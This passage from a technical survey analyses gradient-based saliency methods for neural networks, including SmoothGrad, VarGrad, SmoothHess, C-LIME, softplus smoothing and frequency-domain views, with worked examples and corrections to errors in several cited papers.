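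In their 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey instead classify SmoothGrad and VarGrad as first-derivative methods, one smoothed and the other a variance. Both classifications describe real formulas, and the choice between them depends on the purpose. Someone programming either method needs to compute only first derivatives. The expansion is more informative for someone who wants to know which features of $S$ near $x$ can change the map, provided σ is small enough for its first terms to dominate. Sarpong and Commey also write that both methods estimate the gradient of a smoothed model, but this is true only of SmoothGrad. For $S = x^2/2$, the smoothed model's gradient is $x$, while VarGrad is σ² everywhere.

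### The conjecture about higher-order derivatives

SmoothGrad and VarGrad have higher-order terms, and their maps look better than the plain gradient's. Seo and colleagues therefore cautiously conjecture that higher-order derivatives are connected with good explanations, meaning ones that satisfy sensible axioms.

Their evidence is how some sample maps look, and they did not measure the higher-order terms or the quality of the maps. They explain that computing their series directly is intractable, because it would require listing every admissible combination of inputs at each order and computing the network's derivative for each one. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 inputs, so the second correction to SmoothGrad alone has about 11 billion such combinations.

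The lowest-order terms, however, are easier to estimate. Automatic differentiation can multiply a Hessian by a vector without building the Hessian, using about as much compute as a few gradients. If the vector's entries are random and independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, then squaring each entry of the product and averaging over many such vectors gives the squared length of each Hessian row. This is VarGrad's leading term divided by σ². Averaging the second derivative of the gradient along the same random directions similarly estimates $\Delta G_i$.

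SmoothGrad is of little use for testing the conjecture. Its higher-order terms add up to the difference between the smoothed and the plain gradient, so any improvement credited to higher-order derivatives could equally be credited to smoothing. VarGrad is better suited to testing it. On a network with smooth activations, one could map the lengths of the Hessian's rows at $x$, without added noise, and compare that map with VarGrad at several noise scales. If the Hessian map did as well as VarGrad, that would support the conjecture. If VarGrad did well only at noise scales where its leading term is a poor approximation, the derivatives at $x$ would explain little of its success. Seo and colleagues report no such experiment.

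## Smoothing in ReLU networks, where ordinary second derivatives vanish

Every higher-order derivative of the small network's score is zero at $(2, 1)$, so the Taylor series predicts that SmoothGrad equals the gradient and that VarGrad is zero. The exact values differ:

| | SmoothGrad | VarGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor series, any σ | (0, 2) | (0, 0) |
| Exact, σ = 0.3 | (0.01, 1.99) | (0.01, 0.01) |
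| Exact, σ = 1 | (0.22, 1.74) | (0.20, 0.20) |

Adding more terms to the series in σ doesn't improve the approximation, because they are all zero. The series converges immediately to the wrong number, whereas for a logistic score it diverges. For small σ, the gap between SmoothGrad and the gradient is close to $1 - \Phi(0.71/\sigma)$, where 0.71 is the distance to the nearer kink. At σ = 0.1 the gap is below $10^{-12}$. As σ falls, the gap shrinks faster than any power of σ, so a series in powers of σ cannot represent it. The series is accurate only when the noise rarely reaches a kink.

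### Replacing the network with a smooth function

Seo and colleagues' reply was that networks can approximate smooth functions, which does not help if the derivatives differ. Kinks make this problem worse. The usual smooth replacement for a ReLU is softplus,

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(1 + e^{\beta z}\right)$$

which never differs from $\mathrm{relu}(z)$ by more than $0.69/\beta$. Its second derivative at the kink is $\beta/4$, so the better the approximation, the larger this value becomes. Away from the kink the opposite happens. At $z = 1$, which is what the small network's second unit receives, the second derivative is 0.20 for β = 1 and 0.0005 for β = 10. The Hessian at $(2, 1)$ would therefore depend mostly on a β that training did not determine.

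SmoothGrad equals $\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon\,S(x+\varepsilon)]/\sigma^2$, which contains only values of the score $S$, not its derivatives. If a smooth function $T$ stays within $\eta$ of $S$ everywhere, the SmoothGrad maps of $S$ and $T$ differ by at most $0.8\,\eta/\sigma$ for each feature. So when $\eta$ is much smaller than $\sigma$, the expansion of $T$ describes the network's SmoothGrad map, although the derivatives in it belong to $T$.

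This argument doesn't extend to VarGrad. In the previous section's sine example, removing the ripple would hardly change the score or the SmoothGrad map, but it would remove nearly all of VarGrad.

### After softmax, and with smooth activations

Softmax adds curvature of its own. With two classes, the probability $P$ of the first class is a logistic function of the difference between the raw scores. Write $v$ for the gradient of that difference. Between kinks, the derivatives of $P$ are

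$$\nabla P = P(1-P)\,v, \qquad \nabla^2 P = P(1-P)(1-2P)\,vv^\top$$

This Hessian comes only from the softmax. The length of row $i$ is proportional to $|v_i|$, so VarGrad's leading term ranks the features exactly as the absolute gradient does. The second derivatives here add no information about the features beyond what the gradient gives. The series still misses the kinks, because it extends the local linear piece in all directions and passes it through the softmax. In the two-class example at $(2, 1)$, both probabilities are ½, so this Hessian is zero.

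Torop and colleagues note that raw scores, internal units and regression outputs need some form of smoothing before a Hessian is useful. They cite Lerman and colleagues, who replaced ReLU with GELU before training. GELU computes $z\,\Phi(z)$, which is smooth everywhere, so the Taylor series of a GELU network at least describes the right function. The series can still fail when the noise scale $\sigma$ is large. For a single GELU unit with weights $w$, the noise reaching the unit has standard deviation $\sigma\lVert w\rVert$, and the SmoothGrad series generally diverges when this exceeds 1.

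### What noise does to one ReLU

A single unit $S(x) = \mathrm{relu}(w \cdot x + b)$ is enough to see what replaces the series. Its gradient is $w$ when the unit is on and zero when it is off. Noise on the input changes the value the unit receives by $w \cdot \varepsilon$, a Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma\lVert w\rVert$. Let $D = (w \cdot x + b)/\lVert w\rVert$ be the distance from $x$ to the kink, counted as positive on the side where the unit is on. The noisy unit is then on with probability $p = \Phi(D/\sigma)$, and

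$$\mathrm{SG}_i = w_i\,p, \qquad \mathrm{VarGrad}_i = w_i^2\,p(1-p)$$

Averaging has turned the on/off derivative into a probability, and the variance is that of a coin that lands heads with probability $p$.

| Distance from kink | $p$ | $p(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| σ | 0.841 | 0.134 |
| 2σ | 0.977 | 0.022 |
| 3σ | 0.999 | 0.001 |

VarGrad therefore responds to kinks within about two or three σ of the input, measured perpendicular to the kink. A noisy copy of a large photograph lies hundreds of σ from the original, but almost all of that displacement runs parallel to any given kink.

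With several units in one hidden layer, $S = \sum_k a_k\,\mathrm{relu}(w_k \cdot x + b_k)$, SmoothGrad is the sum of $a_k w_{ki}\,p_k$ over the units. VarGrad is the sum of $a_k^2 w_{ki}^2\,p_k(1-p_k)$, plus covariances between units that tend to switch together. In the small network the two weight vectors are perpendicular, so there are no covariances, and at σ = 1 VarGrad is $0.017 + 0.182 \approx 0.20$ for both features. Most of this comes from the second unit, whose kink is only 0.71 from the input.

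The same sums explain why VarGrad scores the two features equally and the gradient does not. The gradient adds signed weights, so the contributions $+1$ and $-1$ for $x_1$ cancel. VarGrad here adds squared weights, which cannot cancel. It gives $x_1$ a positive value because $x_1$ affects when both units switch, even though a small change in $x_1$ leaves the model's score unchanged.

Kinks also change how VarGrad grows with the noise level σ. On a smooth score, VarGrad grows like σ² when σ is small. For inputs spread evenly around one kink, average VarGrad grows like σ, because more noise carries more of the inputs across the kink. If doubling a small σ in a trained network roughly doubles VarGrad averaged over many images, kinks probably dominate, while a fourfold increase suggests smooth curvature. Neither rule necessarily holds once the noise spans many kinks.

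### Recovering a Hessian from gradients

Averaging the Hessian over noisy copies gives zero for a ReLU network's raw score, because a random copy has no chance of landing exactly on a kink. The Hessian of the averaged score $S_\sigma$ is generally not zero. The derivation that gave Stein's lemma for the smoothed gradient also gives the smoothed Hessian, if one starts from $\nabla S$ instead of $S$:

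$$\nabla^2 S_\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\varepsilon\,\nabla S(x+\varepsilon)^\top\big]$$

Nobody has to differentiate the network twice.

The usual second-order form of Stein's lemma equates this noise–gradient average with $\mathbb{E}[\nabla^2 S(x+\varepsilon)]$, the average of the pointwise Hessians. That form requires a continuous gradient, so it fails for ReLU networks. Torop and colleagues prove that the noise–gradient average still equals the Hessian of $S_\sigma$ for every Lipschitz function (one whose slope stays below some fixed limit), including every ReLU network. They call the result SmoothHess.

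For one ReLU unit the smoothed Hessian is $\phi(D/\sigma)\,ww^\top/(\sigma\lVert w\rVert)$, where $\phi$ is the normal density. It is largest at the kink and fades with distance. For the small network at $(2, 1)$ and σ = 1,

$$\nabla^2 S_\sigma \approx \begin{pmatrix} -0.19 & 0.25 \\ 0.25 & -0.19 \end{pmatrix}$$

although the network's own Hessian there is zero. The positive off-diagonal entry means that raising $x_2$ increases the smoothed derivative for $x_1$.

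To estimate SmoothHess, one multiplies the gradient at each noisy copy of the input by the noise added to that copy, averages the resulting matrices, and makes the average symmetric. SmoothGrad already uses the same gradients. The size of the matrix is a bigger obstacle, because the matrix for a 224 × 224 colour image would have about 23 billion entries.

Torop and colleagues compared SmoothHess with the Hessian of a softplus network on a toy problem. They trained a six-layer ReLU network on a function of two inputs whose mixed second derivative was 5, 3, 12 or −10, depending on the quadrant. These values average 2.5 at the origin, where the quadrants meet. SmoothHess stayed near 2.5 at all but the smallest noise scales, while the softplus Hessian reached it only for a limited range of β. SmoothHess smooths the network's output, which weights all directions around the input equally, whereas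 softplus smooths each unit separately and does not weight them equally. Testing at the origin favours SmoothHess, since equal weighting is clearly right there. Torop and colleagues also report better results than softplus on MNIST, FMNIST (small images of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs).

In *H-Sets*, Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues (2026) use Hessians to find groups of interacting pixels. They report that replacing ReLU with softplus gave noisy interaction patterns. They use a different smooth replacement, but their printed formula jumps from 1 to 0 at $z = 0$, so it probably contains an error.

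SmoothHess also gives a version of VarGrad's leading term that survives kinks. Its entries are the slopes one gets by fitting the gradient at each noisy copy as a linear function of the noise. That fit accounts for part of the gradient's variance, and the remainder cannot be negative:

$$\mathrm{VarGrad}_i = \sigma^2\sum_j \big(\nabla^2 S_\sigma\big)_{ij}^2 + \text{variance left over from the linear fit}$$

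This holds at every noise scale and for any Lipschitz score. In the small network at σ = 1, the first term is about 0.10, half of VarGrad. For a single ReLU, it is 64 per cent of VarGrad at the kink but only 13 per cent at a distance of 2σ. So VarGrad contains second derivatives of the smoothed score $S_\sigma$, plus a remainder that can be larger. The claim that VarGrad captures higher-order derivatives is therefore defensible if it refers to derivatives of $S_\sigma$, not of the network.

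### SmoothGrad as a linear regression

Fitting a linear model to the score, instead of to its gradient, leads back to SmoothGrad. LIME, a widely used gradient-free explanation method, perturbs an input, records the model's outputs, and fits a simple model to them. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) studies a variant for continuous features called C-LIME. C-LIME perturbs the input with Gaussian noise and fits a linear model by ordinary least squares, without LIME's distance weights or its penalty on complex models.

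With infinitely many noisy copies, C-LIME chooses the constant $c$ and slopes $a$ that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(S(x+\varepsilon) - c - a\cdot\varepsilon)^2\big]$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $a$ to zero gives $\sigma^2 a = \mathbb{E}[\varepsilon\,S(x+\varepsilon)]$. By Stein's lemma, $a$ is the SmoothGrad map. Only the lemma requires any smoothness, so the result holds for ReLU networks at any σ. SmoothGrad is therefore the slope of the best linear approximation to the score over the region that the noise covers. For the small network with σ = 1, the best-fitting plane has slopes 0.22 and 1.74.

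The two methods agree only in the limit, and they approach it at different speeds. Agarwal and colleagues show that SmoothGrad comes within $t$ of its limit, with probability at least $1-\delta$, once the number of copies exceeds a constant times

$$\left(\frac{G_{\max}}{t}\right)^2 \ln\frac{d}{\delta}$$

where $G_{\max}$ is the largest possible length of the gradient and $d$ is the number of inputs. The number of inputs enters only through a logarithm. Their bound for C-LIME has an extra factor of $d$, which is easy to understand, because least squares cannot determine $d + 1$ coefficients from fewer than $d + 1$ points. For a 224 × 224 colour image that is over 150,000 noisy copies, against the 50 or so that people use for SmoothGrad. In return, C-LIME works on a model that reveals only its outputs.

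Agarwal and colleagues trained two-layer networks on three tabular datasets with 2, 11 and 15 features. With σ = 1, the average distance between the two explanations became small after about 100 perturbations, far fewer than the bounds require. Convergence was faster with less noise, even though the C-LIME bound grows as σ approaches zero. They suspect that this mismatch comes from their worst-case analysis. That is plausible, because a smooth score is nearly linear over a small region, so a linear fit there is nearly exact. Their networks used ELU, which has a continuous derivative in its standard form, so the experiments did not test the equivalence at kinks.

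Agarwal and colleagues also prove that both limiting explanations are robust, meaning that moving the input by a distance $r$ changes the explanation by at most a multiple of $r$. Their multiple, $G_{\max}/(2\sigma)$, is too small. For $S = |x|$, which two ReLUs can compute exactly, the gradient never exceeds 1 in size, but SmoothGrad is $2\Phi(x/\sigma) - 1$, whose slope at zero is $0.80/\sigma$. The correct multiple is $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,G_{\max}/\sigma \approx 0.80\,G_{\max}/\sigma$. More noise still makes the map more stable, and the bound still does not depend on the number of inputs.

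A robustness test of SmoothGrad and C-LIME moved each data point slightly, ten times, and recorded the largest change in its explanation. For SmoothGrad, this change levelled off once about 200 perturbations were used to compute each explanation, which was earlier than for C-LIME and at a lower value.

### Softplus as built-in noise

Softplus can smooth a network without sampling. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) replace every ReLU with softplus when they compute the explanation and leave the classifier unchanged. The derivative of $\mathrm{softplus}_\beta$ is $1/(1+e^{-\beta z})$, which is also the probability that $z$ plus random noise is positive when the noise follows a logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the Gaussian. So for one ReLU unit, the softplus gradient is exactly the average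 ReLU gradient under logistic noise.

Dombrowski and colleagues match this noise to a Gaussian with standard deviation $\ln 2\,\sqrt{2\pi}/\beta \approx 1.74/\beta$, which they mislabel as a variance. In the small network, input noise with σ = 1 reaches each unit with standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$, which corresponds to β ≈ 1.23. The softplus gradient at $(2, 1)$ is then about $(0.20, 1.75)$, close to the SmoothGrad map of $(0.22, 1.74)$.

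That match requires both units to have weight vectors of the same length. A given β always blurs a unit by $1.74/\beta$ in its pre-activation, which corresponds to $1.74/(\beta\lVert w\rVert)$ in the input. Units with larger weights therefore get less smoothing in input space, while SmoothGrad uses the same σ for all units. So the theorem, which Dombrowski and colleagues state for a one-layer network, covers only a single unit.

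The two methods also differ in how they smooth deep networks. SmoothGrad adds noise only at the input, and that noise passes through every layer, so it reaches different units in correlated form. In a softplus network, each unit passes on a single definite value and is smoothed separately. For deep networks, Dombrowski and colleagues rely on observation and report that the two methods give visually similar maps, both much less noisy than the gradient map. Softplus smoothing is faster because it needs only one forward and one backward pass, while SmoothGrad needs one of each for every noisy copy of the input, typically 10 to 50.

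### Many kinks, and an alternative to sampling

In a deep network, crossing one kink changes only one unit, but a short move can cross many kinks. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* shows that in standard feedforward networks the correlation between gradients decays exponentially with depth, until the gradients resemble white noise. This shattering is much weaker in architectures with skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) still lists shattering among the reasons attribution maps are unstable.

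A shattered gradient is the extreme case of the problem with the Taylor series. The second derivatives are zero at almost every input, yet the gradient at one input is a poor guide to the gradient nearby. Shattered gradients are also hard to smooth by sampling. The error in SmoothGrad falls only as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of noisy copies, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many copies.

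Hill, McKee and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothed Differentiation Efficiently Mitigates Shattered Gradients in Explanations*, propose SmoothDiff to avoid this cost. In a ReLU network the gradient is a product of weight matrices and on/off switches:

$$\nabla S = W_1^\top D_1 W_2^\top D_2 \cdots D_{L-1} W_L^\top$$

Each $D_k$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit in layer $k$ that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. The weights are the same for every noisy copy of the input, so only the $D_k$ are random. SmoothDiff breaks the expected derivative of the whole network into expected derivatives at the nonlinearities. For a ReLU, the expected derivative is the probability $p$ that the unit is on.

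With one hidden layer this is exact, as the formulas for the small network show. With more layers, the average of a product equals the product of the averages only if the switches in different layers are uncorrelated, but they all depend on the same input noise and so can be correlated. Consider $S(x) = \mathrm{relu}(\mathrm{relu}(x) - 1)$ at $x = 0$ with σ = 1. Both units are on only when the noise exceeds 1, so SmoothGrad is 0.159. The inner unit is on with probability 0.5 and the outer unit with probability 0.159, so multiplying the averages gives 0.079, half the correct value. This network is something of a worst case, because the outer unit can be on only if the inner one is. Wide networks may come closer to satisfying the assumption, but that has to be measured.

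Hill and colleagues report that SmoothDiff is more than 100 times faster than SmoothGrad and performs excellently in their experiments and benchmarks. More sampling removes SmoothGrad's error, but any error SmoothDiff makes because of correlated switches remains however much one computes. The most direct test of SmoothDiff as a substitute is therefore to measure how far its map is from a SmoothGrad map averaged over a very large number of noisy copies. Benchmarks are a less direct test because a method may score well by computing something other than SmoothGrad.

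Semantic Pullbacks, another method in this family, from *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025), also uses a formula to soften the on/off decisions. It is meant to produce better explanations in its own right, and it can be combined with SmoothGrad's noise.

### Noise that leaves the range of possible images

SmoothGrad's average also includes kinks that no real image can reach. Suppose the small network's inputs could not be negative. The first unit receives $x_1 + x_2$, so it would be on for every valid input except the origin. But with σ = 1, it is off in 1.7 per cent of the noisy copies of $(2, 1)$, and every copy that turns it off contains a negative number.

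Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation*, measured how often added noise pushes the pixel values of photographs outside the valid range. They made 50 noisy copies of each of 1,000 ImageNet images, with σ at 20 per cent of the pixel range. On average, 12.62 per cent of the noisy pixel values were out of range, and every image had some. They argue that these values are meaningless to the classifier and leave a residue in the saliency map that more sampling cannot remove.

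Their remedy is AdaptGrad, which they published as Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptGrad*. It gives every pixel its own noise scale, in proportion to the distance $m_i$ from the pixel's value to the nearer end of the range. At the setting they recommend, the formula comes to

$$\sigma_i \approx \frac{m_i}{2.24}$$

A mid-grey pixel gets noise of about 22 per cent of the range, slightly more than the usual SmoothGrad setting. In a simulation with pixel values spread evenly over the range, the expected share of invalid values fell from 16 per cent to 1.4 per cent.

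Zhou and colleagues define the residual noise as the probability of leaving the range, so AdaptGrad has less of it by construction. They also report clearer maps and compare the methods on measures such as sparseness and entropy. A concentrated map can score well on those measures even if it highlights the wrong pixels.

AdaptGrad adds no noise to a pixel at either end of the range, because $m_i = 0$ there. In MNIST the background is pure black and much of each stroke is close to pure white, so AdaptGrad adds noise mainly at the edges of the strokes. Its map should then stay close to the plain gradient wherever the noise in those few grey pixels does not move the network across a kink.

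## Frequency analysis: which variations each method keeps

A Taylor series describes the score $S$ through its derivatives at one point. Fourier analysis describes it as a sum of waves, so we can work out how differentiating and averaging change each wave. The Fourier approach works at any noise scale and for networks with kinks.

Frequency here means how fast $S$ varies as the input moves. It is different from spatial frequency, which describes how fine the detail is within an image. The checkerboard gradient map of the earlier linear score has the highest possible spatial frequency, but the score changes at a steady rate as the input moves. The score $\sin(20m)$, where $m$ is the average brightness of the image, oscillates quickly as the image brightens, but its gradient map has the same value at every pixel.

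### SmoothGrad as a band-pass filter

Take one wave in the score, $a\cos(\omega \cdot x + \theta)$. The vector $\omega$ has one entry per feature, and its length $\lVert\omega\rVert$ is the angular frequency. The wave completes a cycle when the input moves a distance $2\pi/\lVert\omega\rVert$ in the direction of $\omega$. Its derivative for feature $i$ is

$$-\omega_i\,a\sin(\omega\cdot x+\theta)$$

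so differentiation multiplies the wave's amplitude by $|\omega_i|$. This is why a ripple too small to matter in the score can dominate the gradient, as in the earlier sine example.

Noise on the input shifts the wave's phase by $\omega\cdot\varepsilon$, a Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2\lVert\omega\rVert^2$, so averaging damps the wave by the same exponential as in that example, $e^{-\sigma^2\lVert\omega\rVert^2/2}$. SmoothGrad therefore multiplies each wave in the score by

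$$|\omega_i|\,e^{-\sigma^2\lVert\omega\rVert^2/2}$$

Along any fixed direction this factor rises with frequency, peaks at $\lVert\omega\rVert = 1/\sigma$ and then falls towards zero. That makes SmoothGrad a band-pass filter on the score, though it is a low-pass filter on the gradient. With one input, the factors are:

| Noise scale | ω = 1 | ω = 5 | ω = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0 (plain gradient) | 1 | 5 | 20 |
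| σ = 0.05 | 1.00 | 4.85 | 12.1 |
| σ = 0.2 | 0.98 | 3.03 | 0.007 |
| σ = 1 | 0.61 | 0.00002 | 0 |

Raising σ lowers every wave's factor, especially for fast waves, so SmoothGrad maps should generally shrink in magnitude and depend more on slow variation as σ grows. A feature that affects the score mainly through fast waves can then rank below one that acts through slow waves. Two SmoothGrad maps of the same image at different σ can therefore disagree even if neither is a poor estimate.

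A "slow" wave can still complete a full cycle over a small change in each pixel value. At σ = 0.15 on pixels scaled from 0 to 1, the strongest wave has a wavelength of about 0.94. If that wave depends equally on all 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour image, it completes a cycle when each value changes by 0.24 per cent of the range.

The SmoothGrad factor, $\omega e^{-\sigma^2\omega^2/2}$, peaks at $\omega = 1/\sigma$, but that frequency need not dominate a particular map. For example, a kink contains waves of every frequency, with amplitudes that fall as $1/\omega^2$. Multiplying these amplitudes by the SmoothGrad factor gives $e^{-\sigma^2\omega^2/2}/\omega$, which decreases with frequency, so the slowest waves are the largest.

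### Where the removed variation goes

VarGrad picks up what SmoothGrad averages away. For a score made of finitely many waves, one can average the squared maps over all inputs, and the products of different waves then cancel. If $q = e^{-\sigma^2\lVert\omega\rVert^2}$, a wave's average squared gradient splits as follows:

| σ‖ω‖ | Squared SmoothGrad, $q$ | VarGrad, $1-q$ | SmoothGrad-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
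| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 1 |

For slow waves, $1-q$ is close to $\sigma^2\lVert\omega\rVert^2$. Multiplying this by the squared gradient, which contains $\omega_i^2$, gives the squared Hessian row term from the Taylor expansion. For fast waves, VarGrad keeps nearly the whole squared gradient, and the Hessian term no longer approximates VarGrad. SmoothGrad-squared keeps the whole squared gradient at every frequency when averaged over inputs. At a single input, it averages the squared gradient over a surrounding region that widens with σ.

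### The published formula for squared gradients

*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, by Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, gives a different account of SmoothGrad-squared. The paper describes each method by a distribution of perturbed inputs, an "explainer" applied to each input (usually the gradient), and a summary statistic. SmoothGrad and SmoothGrad-squared differ only in the statistic, and VarGrad needs both statistics. The score in the paper is the log-probability of a class, after softmax.

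For squared gradients, equation 3 of the paper states, up to constants,

$$\mathbb{E}_p\big[(\nabla S)^2\big] = \int \lVert\omega\rVert^2\,|\hat S(\omega)|^2\,|\widehat{\sqrt p}(\omega)|^2\,d\omega$$

where $p$ is the density of the noise and hats mark Fourier transforms. With Gaussian noise the last factor falls exponentially with squared frequency, so SmoothGrad-squared would be a band-pass filter too.

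This formula can't be right in general. Its right-hand side doesn't depend on the input being explained, so it would give every image the same map. Moving to another input changes the phases of the waves in $S$ but not their sizes, and $|\hat S|^2$ contains only the sizes. The appendix places the origin at the input being explained, but that shift doesn't change $|\hat S|^2$.

The appendix's last step is wrong. The derivation convolves the gradient with $\sqrt p$, squares the result and integrates over all inputs. That integral equals the right-hand side, but the appendix then equates it with $\int (\nabla S)^2\,p$, which multiplies the gradient by $\sqrt p$ at each point instead of convolving the two.

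Assuming that the gradient varies in the same way around every input does not fix the formula. Independence from the input would then not be a problem, but the average squared gradient would not depend on σ either, while the right-hand side still would.

For Gaussian noise, the formula describes a squared SmoothGrad map at noise scale $\sqrt2\,\sigma$, summed over all inputs, apart from a factor common to all features. The formula squares the gradients after averaging them, whereas SmoothGrad-squared squares them before averaging. In the sine example at σ = 0.2, the formula would multiply the ripple's power by $e^{-32}$, yet the ripple accounts for about two thirds of the SmoothGrad-squared value.

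### How σ can reverse a ranking

The paper uses the formula to prove that changing σ can reverse a SmoothGrad-squared ranking. The proof gives each pixel a wave of equal power but different frequency. With little noise the faster pixel ranks higher, and with more noise the slower one does. (The printed proof attaches the same inequality to both cases, and its threshold applies to σ², not σ.)

The argument works for SmoothGrad but not for SmoothGrad-squared. Take $S = \sin x_1 + \sin 5x_2$ at $(0, 0)$:

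| σ | SmoothGrad | SmoothGrad-squared |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | (0.98, 3.03) | (0.96, 14.19) |
| 0.5 | (0.88, 0.22) | (0.80, 12.50) |

SmoothGrad's ranking reverses at σ ≈ 0.37. SmoothGrad-squared ranks $x_2$ first at every σ.

A SmoothGrad-squared ranking can still reverse as σ changes, for another reason. Let $S = x_1 + 2\,\mathrm{relu}(x_2 - 1)$, again at $(0, 0)$. The value for $x_1$ is always 1, and the value for $x_2$ is $4\Phi(-1/\sigma)$, which is 0.09 at σ = 0.5 and 1.23 at σ = 2. The ranking reverses because wider noise more often reaches the region $x_2 > 1$, where $S$ is more sensitive to $x_2$ than to $x_1$. So the paper's conclusion still holds, and the SmoothGrad-squared maps in its ResNet50 examples change visibly with σ. But we can't infer from a change in ranking alone which frequencies a pixel acts through.

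### Integrated gradients as a rectangular average

Integrated gradients weights every point between baseline and input equally and all other points zero, so along the line its weights form a rectangle. Let $\kappa = \omega\cdot(x - x')$ be the change in a wave's phase from baseline to input. Averaging along the line multiplies the gradient of that wave by

$$\frac{\sin(\kappa/2)}{\kappa/2}$$

and replaces its phase with the phase at the midpoint. The damping is only about $1/\kappa$, much weaker than the Gaussian's, and the factor changes sign as κ grows. A wave perpendicular to the line has κ = 0, so it passes undamped however fast it is.

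This qualifies the theorem in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* that any perturbation suppresses high frequencies. The proof requires noise with a density over the whole input space, and noise confined to a line in a many-dimensional space has no such density. The paper analyses integrated gradients one pixel at a time, where this problem doesn't arise.

With one input, the final multiplication by $x - x'$ cancels the decay, so a wave of amplitude $a$ contributes at most $2a$ to the attribution at any frequency. Completeness requires this bound because the wave can't change the score by more than $2a$.

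### The case for squaring

The paper also shows that integrating over only part of the line can change an attribution's sign, and illustrates this on ResNet50. It concludes that a negative sign need not mean a negative contribution, and that maps made at different scales can cancel when added. Squaring the values before adding them prevents this cancellation.

Another argument concerns symmetric noise. If $S$ rises equally on both sides of the input, the gradients on the two sides are opposite and SmoothGrad averages them to zero. For $S = x^2/2$ at $x = 0$, SmoothGrad is 0 at every noise scale, but SmoothGrad-squared and VarGrad are both σ². This argument doesn't use equation 3, so the error there doesn't affect it, but it supports VarGrad equally well. And squaring has a cost, since it loses the direction of the effect even where that direction is the same at every noisy copy. (The paper's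 pixel-removal scores mostly favour squares, as a later section discusses.)

To avoid relying on one noise scale, the paper proposes SpectralLens, which averages SmoothGrad-squared maps over values of σ drawn uniformly between zero and a maximum. The maximum is set by measuring how the uncertainty of the network's predictions changes with noise. Averaging over σ is the same as drawing noise from a mixture of narrow and wide Gaussians, so SpectralLens can be described without frequencies, as SmoothGrad-squared with a different noise distribution. The method still depends on the range of σ.

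A companion map, ArgLens, shows the σ at which each pixel's SmoothGrad-squared value is largest. According to the paper, a low σ suggests that the pixel acts through high frequencies. But in the ReLU example above, the SmoothGrad-squared value for $x_2$ keeps rising with σ only because the kink is some distance away.

### Simpler maps and the explanation gap

If smoothing removes part of the network's behaviour, a cleaner map may be a less faithful one. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, treat a smoothed map as the gradient of a surrogate $\tilde S$, a simpler function that stands in for the network. They define the explanation gap as

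$$\int_{x\in\mathcal X}\lVert\nabla S(x)-\nabla\tilde S(x)\rVert^2\,dx$$

over the training data $\mathcal X$. The gradient map has a gap of zero by definition. For SmoothGrad the surrogate is the smoothed score $S_\sigma$, so one could compute the gap directly as the squared distance between the SmoothGrad and gradient maps.

For most methods the surrogate is unknown, so Mehrpanah and colleagues measure a proxy. They compute the average spatial frequency of each map, which they call expected frequency, and take the absolute difference between this value and the gradient map's. They are using spatial detail in the maps to estimate how fast the score varies with the input. They justify this by arguing that the high-frequency ends of the two spectra decay at related rates when neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated. In the proof, they model the network as a kernel method, reduce the training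 set to one image, and assume without proof that the learned features are also spatially smooth.

They tested seven methods, averaging over 1,000 images. The comparison included Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse map from a late layer and enlarges it, and DeepLIFT and LRP, which pass the score back through the layers by their own rules. Two of the networks were small convolutional networks trained on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, one with ReLU and one with softplus. Each entry gives expected frequency, with the measured gap in brackets, on a common scale:

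| Method | ReLU network | Softplus network | ResNet50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | .390 (0) | .202 (0) | .263 (0) | .222 (0) |
| SmoothGrad | .286 (.104) | .196 (.005) | .247 (.017) | .221 (.001) |
| Integrated gradients | .396 (.007) | .205 (.003) | .253 (.010) | .221 (.001) |
| Guided backpropagation | .300 (.090) | .202 (.000) | .294 (.031) | .222 (.000) |
| DeepLIFT | .394 (.005) | .204 (.002) | .254 (.009) | .224 (.003) |
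| Grad-CAM | .293 (.097) | .177 (.025) | .133 (.130) | .181 (.041) |
| LRP | .394 (.005) | undefined | .282 (.019) | undefined |

On the ReLU network, SmoothGrad lowers the expected frequency by about a quarter but has the largest gap in that column. Training with softplus lowers the frequency of the gradient map itself by almost half, with no gap. However, the resulting map is faithful to a different network, and Mehrpanah and colleagues found that smoother activations reduced validation accuracy when they trained without an accuracy cap.

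The proxy is weak evidence of faithfulness. A gradient map moved ten pixels to the left, wrapping around at the edges, would have a gap of zero while highlighting the wrong pixels, because the proxy is insensitive to shifts. Mehrpanah and colleagues count this insensitivity as an advantage. Guided backpropagation probably has a gap of zero on the softplus network and the transformer because it alters only ReLUs, and neither network has any (the transformer uses GELU). On ResNet50, guided backpropagation has a higher expected frequency than the gradient map, so its gap there doesn't come from simplification.

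In convolutional networks trained on four datasets, sharper activations gave higher expected frequencies on average, as the theory predicts. Vision transformers trained from scratch were an exception. The gradient map of the smoother GELU version had a slightly higher expected frequency (.248) than that of the ReLU version (.239).

### Filtering detail out of the picture

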